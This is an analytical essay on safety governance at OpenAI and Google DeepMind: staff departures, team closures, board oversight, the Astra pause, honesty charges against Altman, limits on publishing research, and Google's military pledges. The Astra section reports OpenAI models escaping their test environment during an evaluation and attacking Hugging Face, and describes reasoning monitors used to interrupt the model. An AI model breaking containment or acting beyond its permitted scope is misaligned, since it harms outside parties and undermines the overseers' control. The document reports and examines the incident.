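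Steven Adler led safety work on both product launches and longer-term systems during four years at OpenAI. In January 2025 he announced that he had left, calling the race towards AGI "a very risky gamble" and saying that no lab had solved alignment (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). That criticism applied to the whole industry, but three months later he commented on OpenAI's own revised Preparedness Framework. He was "overall happy" to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Anyone can check this by comparing the two versions of the framework. The change also matters for testing, since models with such training show what someone determined to misuse them could do.

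Adler's *New York Times* article in October 2025 drew on his experience in product safety. OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults and said it had reduced the risks to users' mental health. Adler wanted it to publish the evidence for that claim. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, opposed the same plan inside the company. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, accusing her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew points to the timing, but timing alone cannot establish why OpenAI dismissed her.

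Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, wrote that she had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. In February 2026 she published an objection to advertising in ChatGPT that was only partly about safety in Leike's sense. She compared OpenAI to Facebook and called users' conversations an "archive of human candor". The company had said it would label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected it to break those rules because it was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", but she did not claim that it had already done so.

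Her argument is about the same conflict between rules and revenue that the nuclear advisers had in mind, but at an earlier stage. A new product can make a company more tempted to overrule people later, even if it overrules no one at launch. But this is a prediction about incentives, so it cannot show that OpenAI's safety culture had already failed. Altman's defence is that advertising pays for free access, which is a real benefit to weigh against the risk.

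Two other former OpenAI employees spoke anonymously to Obsolete. One said that Aleksander Mądry, the first head of the team that tested for catastrophic risks, had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. The other said they could never work out which safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them, or "who was working on it". The second complaint is telling because the IAEA's advisers regarded clear responsibility for safety as a basic requirement.

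### The teams that OpenAI closed

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that did safety-related work. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) treats the closures as a pattern, but the teams did quite different jobs.

| Team | Task | How it ended | What happened to the people | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much smarter than people | May 2024, days after its leaders resigned | OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams | Kahn |
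| AGI Readiness | Advising OpenAI and policymakers on preparing for AGI | October 2024, as Brundage left | The economists went to the new chief economist and the rest to various teams | Meyer |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the development of AGI true to OpenAI's mission | February 2026, after 16 months | The leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July | Tech Brew, TNW, Gizmodo |

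The Preparedness team, set up in 2023, is a disputed fourth case. It assessed whether models could help cause catastrophes such as biological attacks, and designed safeguards. Its leadership changed often. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded Mądry but left the role in early 2025 to work as an "intern" on healthcare products, and OpenAI then spread the work across several teams. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman warned that it would be "a stressful job", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

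The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, about five months after Scandinaro arrived. He stayed at the company to work on recursive self-improvement. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement added to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW observed that this arrangement was not in dispute. The two sides disagree about whether separate specialists under one manager still count as a team.

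In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left the same month. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### When closing a team lowers safety

Critics often argue that safety at OpenAI fell because the company dissolved a safety team. This follows only if the company lost something the team had supplied, such as its research, its funding and compute, or its authority to delay a launch. If the same people do the same work elsewhere in the company with equal resources and authority, the change is only organisational.

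The argument that products came first is fairly strong for Superalignment. The research did not stop, because some of the team's members moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. But both leaders had left, and if Daniel Kokotajlo's count is right, almost half of the people working on the safety of future AGI left OpenAI in 2024. The sources say the shortage of compute came before the team was closed, which would make the closure more a result of its decline than the cause. None of this shows whether ChatGPT was unsafe to use in 2024, because the team worked on systems that did not yet exist.

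AGI Readiness gave advice and had no reported power over releases. Its closure removed a group of internal critics, though Brundage could criticise more freely from outside. Mission Alignment is even weaker evidence that products came first. It had seven members, and Achiam said its research was "wrapping up". TNW calls it the successor to Superalignment, but its job was to keep the company faithful to its purpose rather than to solve a technical problem.

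Preparedness is different because its assessments bore directly on whether OpenAI should release a model, so the nuclear advisers' call for independent units applies most clearly to it. Chen argued in his July memo that bringing safety into model development would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions. Critics reply that a safety team inside a research division has less leverage to delay a product. TNW gives both sides, and its strongest argument for OpenAI is that a central risk team can end up filing warnings without anyone acting on them, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner.

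Both arguments can be right at different stages. Specialists close to the work are more likely to notice a danger, but people outside the chain of command are better able to insist that the company address it. So a company that moves its safety staff into research needs someone elsewhere who can say no. At OpenAI, a board committee is meant to do this.

### The board committee and the pause of August 2026

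OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, thirteen days after Leike resigned, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman was a member, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions as chief executive, a problem that Fortune (2024) raised at once. In September OpenAI made the committee independent, without Altman and led by Zico Kolter. OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Within a year of the committee's founding, most of its original staff experts had left the company or changed jobs.

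Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI tests models before release and does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, remains involved, reviewing important changes to the framework. The Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. According to the Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since tested advanced models for the US government.

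In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. The company's safeguards had concentrated on the release decision, but this harm happened before any such decision. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough and said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

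On 7 August, OpenAI paused some internal work on an unreleased model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that the company halted activities that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements. It also began to monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour and to interrupt the model when necessary. Glaese said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the new standard.

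This is the best evidence on OpenAI's side, because a rule delayed an important product. The pause was partial, and Altman already hoped it would not last "too long", Fiegerman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing scores for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, a delay of weeks is what the framework was supposed to produce, if OpenAI used the time to fix the controls. OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, described work on securing its research environments, on monitoring and on alignment.

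That August, Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was still ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He moved to Anthropic, a competitor, in 2024 and has not seen OpenAI from inside for two years, so this remark deserves less weight than his original one. TNW pointed out that OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause. If safety staff forced it on colleagues who wanted to continue, it is strong evidence that safety concerns can prevail there, but it reveals much less about what the company would do when such an incident was not in the news if everyone agreed to it because the attack on Hugging Face still was.

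## Honesty: charges against OpenAI's leaders and its control of research

OpenAI's replies to its safety critics carry weight only if people can believe its leaders. Several people who worked closely with Sam Altman, its chief executive, have said under oath that they could not believe what he told them. Their complaints include both lying and withholding facts from the people whose job is to supervise him. A company can also mislead the public by letting staff publish welcome research findings and discouraging the rest, even if every paper it releases is accurate.

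Some of the charges rest on documents or on facts that OpenAI accepts, and others on testimony from someone who took part in the conversation at issue. The weakest rest on hearsay.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They wrote publicly that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The phrase could cover false statements or omissions, and the directors gave no examples of either.

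The directors hurt themselves by not explaining clearly why they had dismissed Altman. Fortune recalled that this made him look like the victim of clumsy amateurs. Executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without him, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back as chief executive within days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

Toner finally gave examples in May 2024, on The TED AI Show podcast. Fortune reported her saying that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example is that the directors learned from Twitter about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman appears to accept this, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that checks her claims one by one. He explained that the company had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research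 preview, which plausibly explains why nobody thought to tell the board, since few people expected the chatbot to become famous. It is still a clear case of withholding, because the directors were supposed to judge whether OpenAI's products served the public and could not judge one they had not heard of.

She also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. His ownership is documented, and he gave up control of the fund in April 2024. OpenAI had said that it put the fund in his name to get started quickly and that the arrangement was temporary. If he stood to gain nothing from the fund, his claim to have no financial interest may have been true in substance, but the directors needed to know about his ownership to judge that for themselves.

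Two of Toner's other charges are more serious and harder to check. She claimed that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. She also accused him of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* noted that this matched earlier reporting in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. But the newspapers may have relied on the same small group of people, and Toner published no document to support either charge.

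### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave the directors their most detailed case against Altman. In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial copy of his testimony posted online, shows how he put together his case against Altman.

One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots to support his complaints about Altman. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.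 He wanted the board to dismiss Altman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo, Sutskever repeatedly conceded that he had not checked what Murati told him.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Whether he checked | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misled Murati about whether a model needed an internal safety review | From Murati, with screenshots | He did not ask Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue | Hearsay from Sutskever, though Murati later testified to it herself |
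| Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | From his own dealings with Altman | Not needed | First-hand testimony |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | From Murati, with screenshots | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings | Hearsay |
| Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | From Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap | He did not ask Lightcap | Hearsay at two removes |

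The memo's claim that Y Combinator dismissed Altman is second-hand, and the firm's co-founder Paul Graham, who was involved, has publicly denied it. Graham says he asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

Even the first-hand example is open to a milder reading. A chief executive who tells two ambitious researchers different things about who will be in charge may be lying to one of them, or he may be avoiding a quarrel or changing his mind. Colleagues could reasonably stop trusting him even if he hadn't lied.

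Sutskever told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand information should lead to further investigation. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to others, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but did not know whether they had. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. But when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode, he said no.

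Sutskever repeated the central charge to the jury in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes him as saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, and reports that he said he had gathered evidence for about a year. The deposition describes a less methodical effort, in which he considered removing Altman for at least a year and collected the screenshots when the directors asked.

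Sutskever has reasons both to go easy on Altman and to criticize him. He valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and said in the deposition that he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he had complained in the memo that Altman undermined him personally, and he now runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence. In 2023 he expressed regret and voted to bring Altman back, but this is only limited evidence in Altman's favor. Toner had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever disagreed, so he could have believed that Altman lied and still thought that removing him would do more harm.

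The directors' judgement drew criticism too. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, and the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyers asked him about the episode and about an article in which Toner had praised Anthropic, suggesting that some directors favoured a competitor. That may bear on the directors' motives, but it does not affect whether Altman told them about ChatGPT.

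### Murati's testimony

Murati is a better witness than Sutskever on the safety review because she took part in the conversations. OpenAI's deployment safety board examined models before release. In a recorded deposition that the jury saw in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She then asked Kwon and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which came up when Eddy questioned Sutskever about the same episode.

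This is the most damaging specific charge of lying, because it concerns a safety check and comes from a participant under oath. Murati could testify to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she could not know what Altman believed, and he might have misunderstood Kwon or misremembered his advice. Her account also does not establish that OpenAI skipped the review. Sutskever, who had included the episode in his memo, said he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review.

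Murati's wider complaint was that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she also found him deceptive at times and accused him of "creating chaos". Bloomberg's report of the trial says she blamed Musk for the chaos, but that is hard to reconcile with her remarks quoted elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman disputed the charges of dishonesty when he testified.

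Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony agree partly because Murati was Sutskever's source, so they count as only one witness to the safety-review episode. Toner and McCauley, by contrast, knew firsthand what Altman had and had not told the board.

### The outside review

After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

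OpenAI cited the review when Toner spoke out that May. Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. He said the review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

The finding about safety does not contradict Toner. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believe what he says, including about safety processes, without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. In the summary that OpenAI published, the firm did not say whether Altman had lied, and OpenAI has never released the full report. Dishonest conduct does not always oblige a board to dismiss someone. Asked whether he doubted the integrity of the investigation, Sutskever said he had been too far removed from it to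 judge, though he knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers.

Many of these allegations now reach the public through *The OpenAI Files*, a website that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched in June 2025. It gathers news reports, court documents and statements by former staff about OpenAI's leadership and structure. The groups say they took no money from OpenAI's competitors. The site is a convenient index to the criticism, but it seldom corroborates allegations independently because it draws mostly on already published material.

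### Nonprofit control as a promise

Former employees have also accused OpenAI of betraying the trust of people it hired. They did so in support of Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, alleging that they had abandoned their commitment to keep it a nonprofit. Musk owns xAI, a rival developer, so a judgement that removed Altman or unwound OpenAI's structure would have helped his business. OpenAI maintained that the lawsuit's main purpose was to hurt a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

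In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) described it as support for Musk's effort to preserve the company's nonprofit status. At the time, OpenAI planned to make the nonprofit an independent organisation that would no longer control the business.

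The former employees argued that people had joined OpenAI partly because a nonprofit controlled it. OpenAI had told recruits that a charity with a duty to humanity, and no duty to investors, would make the final decisions. People had made career decisions on that basis and could not get those years back if OpenAI gave up nonprofit control. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented them, wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", according to NBC San Diego.

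One signatory, Todor Markov, went further, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" and accusing him of misleading staff about the company's exit agreements. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, also reports that Markov expected to lose money if Musk won, which is some reason to think he was sincere. His judgment of Altman's character is still an opinion, and outsiders can test only the particular statements behind it.

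OpenAI replied that its nonprofit was "not going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It said it was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and xAI had done, and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. That was a fair point about their possible bias, but the reply as a whole was a weaker answer to their argument. The former employees said OpenAI had promised them that the nonprofit would control the company, and a nonprofit can survive and pursue the same mission without that control.

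The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not accept the brief because she found that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. She did not rule on whether the former employees' claims about their recruitment were true.

They had more success outside the courtroom. Less than two weeks after the twelve submitted their brief, and before the judge refused it, former staff joined the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and others in urging state officials to step in. Fortune covered their open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The October 2025 restructuring followed that decision and removed the cap on investors' profits.

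OpenAI changed the plan that the former employees had opposed, and the Foundation can still replace every director. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what else the promise included. People who joined because a charity could overrule investors still have that protection on paper, but those who joined because profits above the cap would go to the charity do not. OpenAI's best defence came from Sutskever, who told the jury that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports. But recruits could inspect the structure, whereas they had to trust the company's leaders about the mission.

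### Former insiders at the Musk trial

The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted about three weeks. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit. Much of the testimony concerned whether Altman could be trusted, and Musk's lawyers cross-examined him about criticisms from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

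McCauley gave the fullest account from the board's side in a video deposition. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that she listed complaints from senior staff, resistance to oversight and lies among the directors' concerns. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She could speak to the directors' reasons for acting, which OpenAI's critics and defenders dispute. Other parts of her testimony were hearsay, such as her statement that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

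Campbell, who worked on safety policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the company was becoming less focused on research and more focused on products. She was also concerned that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley had less experience with safety. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI needed huge amounts of computing power but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony supports the charge that OpenAI changed direction but adds little about Altman's honesty, since she did not describe him misleading her.

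Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who had earned at least $300,000 for his work on the case. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no firsthand knowledge of what happened, so his opinion applies only if the lawyers' account was true.

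OpenAI attacked Musk's motives as well as his evidence. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, through either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt suggested, through hours of questions, that Musk worried about safety mainly when somebody else was in charge. These are good reasons to be wary of Musk's own account. They apply less to Murati, Campbell and McCauley, who testified about what they had seen and were not suing anyone.

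On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, after two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to bring his claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The court dismissed the claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves.

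The verdict therefore neither cleared Altman of dishonesty nor found that OpenAI had kept its promises. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis in Chinese, explains that the jurors had instructions on their form to stop once they had decided that the claims were late. The day after the verdict, Musk's lawyers asked the judge for a ruling that would let them appeal at once. By August she had not granted it, Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and she had appointed a mediator. None of the remaining claims requires a court to decide whether Altman misled his board.

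### What OpenAI lets its researchers publish

Companies have good reasons to review what their staff publish, since a paper can reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. The charge against OpenAI is that it has also used its influence over research to protect its image, which would distort what the public and governments know about AI. Suppose a company's economists complete ten studies, five of which find that AI destroys jobs, and the company publishes only the other five. Even if every published study is accurate, a legislator who reads them will get the wrong idea about AI's effect on jobs.

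The earliest dispute involved Toner, a director, who in October 2023 co-wrote a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Altman rebuked her for it, according to Fortune. Sutskever, who was hardly an ally of Altman's by then, thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member and at one point supported asking her to leave. He recalled that the article praised Anthropic. One can reasonably argue that a director should raise criticism inside the boardroom first, and the incident is poor evidence of how OpenAI treated its researchers.

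Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. Such an effect is hard to document, because people who expect a refusal may never write the paper. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but it did not address the claim about lobbyists. Kokotajlo had worked there for two years and could report the mood among his colleagues, but he did not name any paper that the company had blocked.

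Miles Brundage made a milder version of this criticism two months later. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* lists "more freedom to publish" among his reasons for going. He thought some company limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but they had become too restrictive for him. His account is useful because he was not trying to damage the company, and because he describes the limits as a result of its growing prominence, without suggesting a plan to hide anything.

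The most specific accusation concerns OpenAI's economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's research team, left in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Wired's sources for the message were anonymous. Landymore, in *Closed Book*, says there were four and repeats their claim that OpenAI had grown more guarded about work showing that AI could harm the economy. At least one other economist had left the team.

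Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the concerns in an internal memo. He wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he argued, it should build solutions to the problems it found as well as publish papers about them. An employer can reasonably want its economists to help fix problems, but a company that waits for a solution before publishing bad news will publish some of it late. Kwon did not say in the memo whether OpenAI had held anything back.

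Cunningham's message is a first-hand judgement, but the public knows it only through reporters. No one has produced a finished study that OpenAI suppressed. The company did publish some of his economic research, including a paper he co-wrote on how people use ChatGPT, though such a study is less likely to embarrass OpenAI than one on the jobs its product replaces. Cunningham has since joined the evaluation group METR, where he measures what AI systems can do and models recursive self-improvement, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

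## Safety pledges: when a changed policy is a broken promise

All three labs have rewritten some of their safety commitments. When a company does this, critics often accuse it of breaking its word, and the company replies that it has updated a policy. Both can be true, because a company may have good reasons to revise a rule it wrote before anyone knew what the technology could do and still owe something to the people who trusted the old one.

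### What makes a revision a breach

A commitment that a company states as binding ("we will not") is harder to change without breaking a promise than a goal ("we aim to"). Vague wording weakens even a firm commitment, as it did with OpenAI's pledge of computing power for work on superintelligence. People who relied on a commitment, for example by taking a job, selling a business or drafting a law because of it, have a stronger complaint than people who merely approved of it.

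Openness counts in the company's favour. If it announces and explains a change before the commitment comes due, people have a chance to object or leave. They have no such chance if the company changes its conduct but leaves the written pledge unchanged.

The hardest thing to judge is whether the reason for the commitment still holds. Keeping the promise is pointless if the danger has gone away, but if the danger remains and the promise has only become harder to keep, the company is dropping it just when people wanted it to apply.

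### Google's promises about weapons

Google's broadest commitment dates from 2014, when DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and its chief executive until August 2026, has said the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner (2026), a former safety researcher at the lab, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. As one of the sellers, Hassabis should know the terms, but the public has only his account of them.

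In 2018 the lab, its co-founders and several senior Google researchers signed a narrower pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision. The signatories included Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

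Google published its AI Principles in the same year, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that the company then abandoned. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year because of the principles, according to the longer account that Alex Turner published as turntrout.

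On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that contained neither prohibition. He cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

Google had stated the prohibitions categorically, and its staff had relied on them. DeepMind employees who wrote against military contracts in May 2024 based their case on the principles. They made up about 5 per cent of the lab's workforce, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Google did announce the change. But while competition makes it more expensive to stay out of weapons work, it doesn't make the weapons less dangerous. Google's best answer is that refusing has become dangerous too, if authoritarian states are building military AI and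 democracies fall behind.

In an interview after the change, Hassabis also maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles". But Google once refused certain work outright and now decides case by case, using a test Turner describes as whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. That is a change in principles, even if, on the most charitable reading, Google had always weighed benefits against harms. Employees who took Hassabis at his word would have been misled about what their work could support.

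### The Pentagon contract

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its sales to other businesses. OpenAI reached a deal in February. Google signed a contract for classified work in late April, the same day more than 600 employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse.

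The best available description of the terms comes from a person who spoke to The Information, as summarised in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". However, it gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help the government adjust the models' safety filters on request.

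Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that wording such as "should not be used for" has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person stands between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Even a person in that position may offer little protection. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said it was almost impossible for an operator to meaningfully review hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time.

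Google presented the deal as an extension of an agreement from the previous November. Its spokesperson said the company still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest* reports that Reuters described the restrictions as firmer than The Information did. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes a memo to staff in which Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

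It is uncertain whether the contract breaks the 2018 pledge. Supplying a general-purpose model to an army is not obviously the same as supporting autonomous weapons, and IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets on their own. Turner replies that Google has signed away its means of finding out and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He is right that Google can no longer check, but this does not show that it broke the pledge.

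Google's conduct is harder to defend under the 2014 condition. If Hassabis described the condition correctly, it covered all military use, so the Pentagon contract contradicts it unless the founders released Google from the condition.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner gives the most detailed account of how much these promises counted inside the company. His account starts with immigration enforcement. In January 2026, federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the relevant parts of the Department of Homeland Security. He set out to end those sales. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted use, he turned to trying to stop a military deal without firm limits.

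Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but would care about losing someone it could not replace. So he focused on Dean, who had called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful" and had publicly restated his opposition to autonomous weapons. Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures on an internal petition asking Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal. Turner also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times later reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company.

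Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that Google could have put to the Pentagon. Its contract language would have prohibited autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business and a ten-day limit on delays. Executives could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed when they did. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. Over lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

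On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not answer until he reminded them, and then one referred him to more junior colleagues. Those colleagues seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no response for months. Turner went back to the senior staff, pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline was 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They read the message but never replied.

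Later that month, Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 pm that Google had signed. He says the company never announced the deal internally. He left on 9 June without another job, and says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

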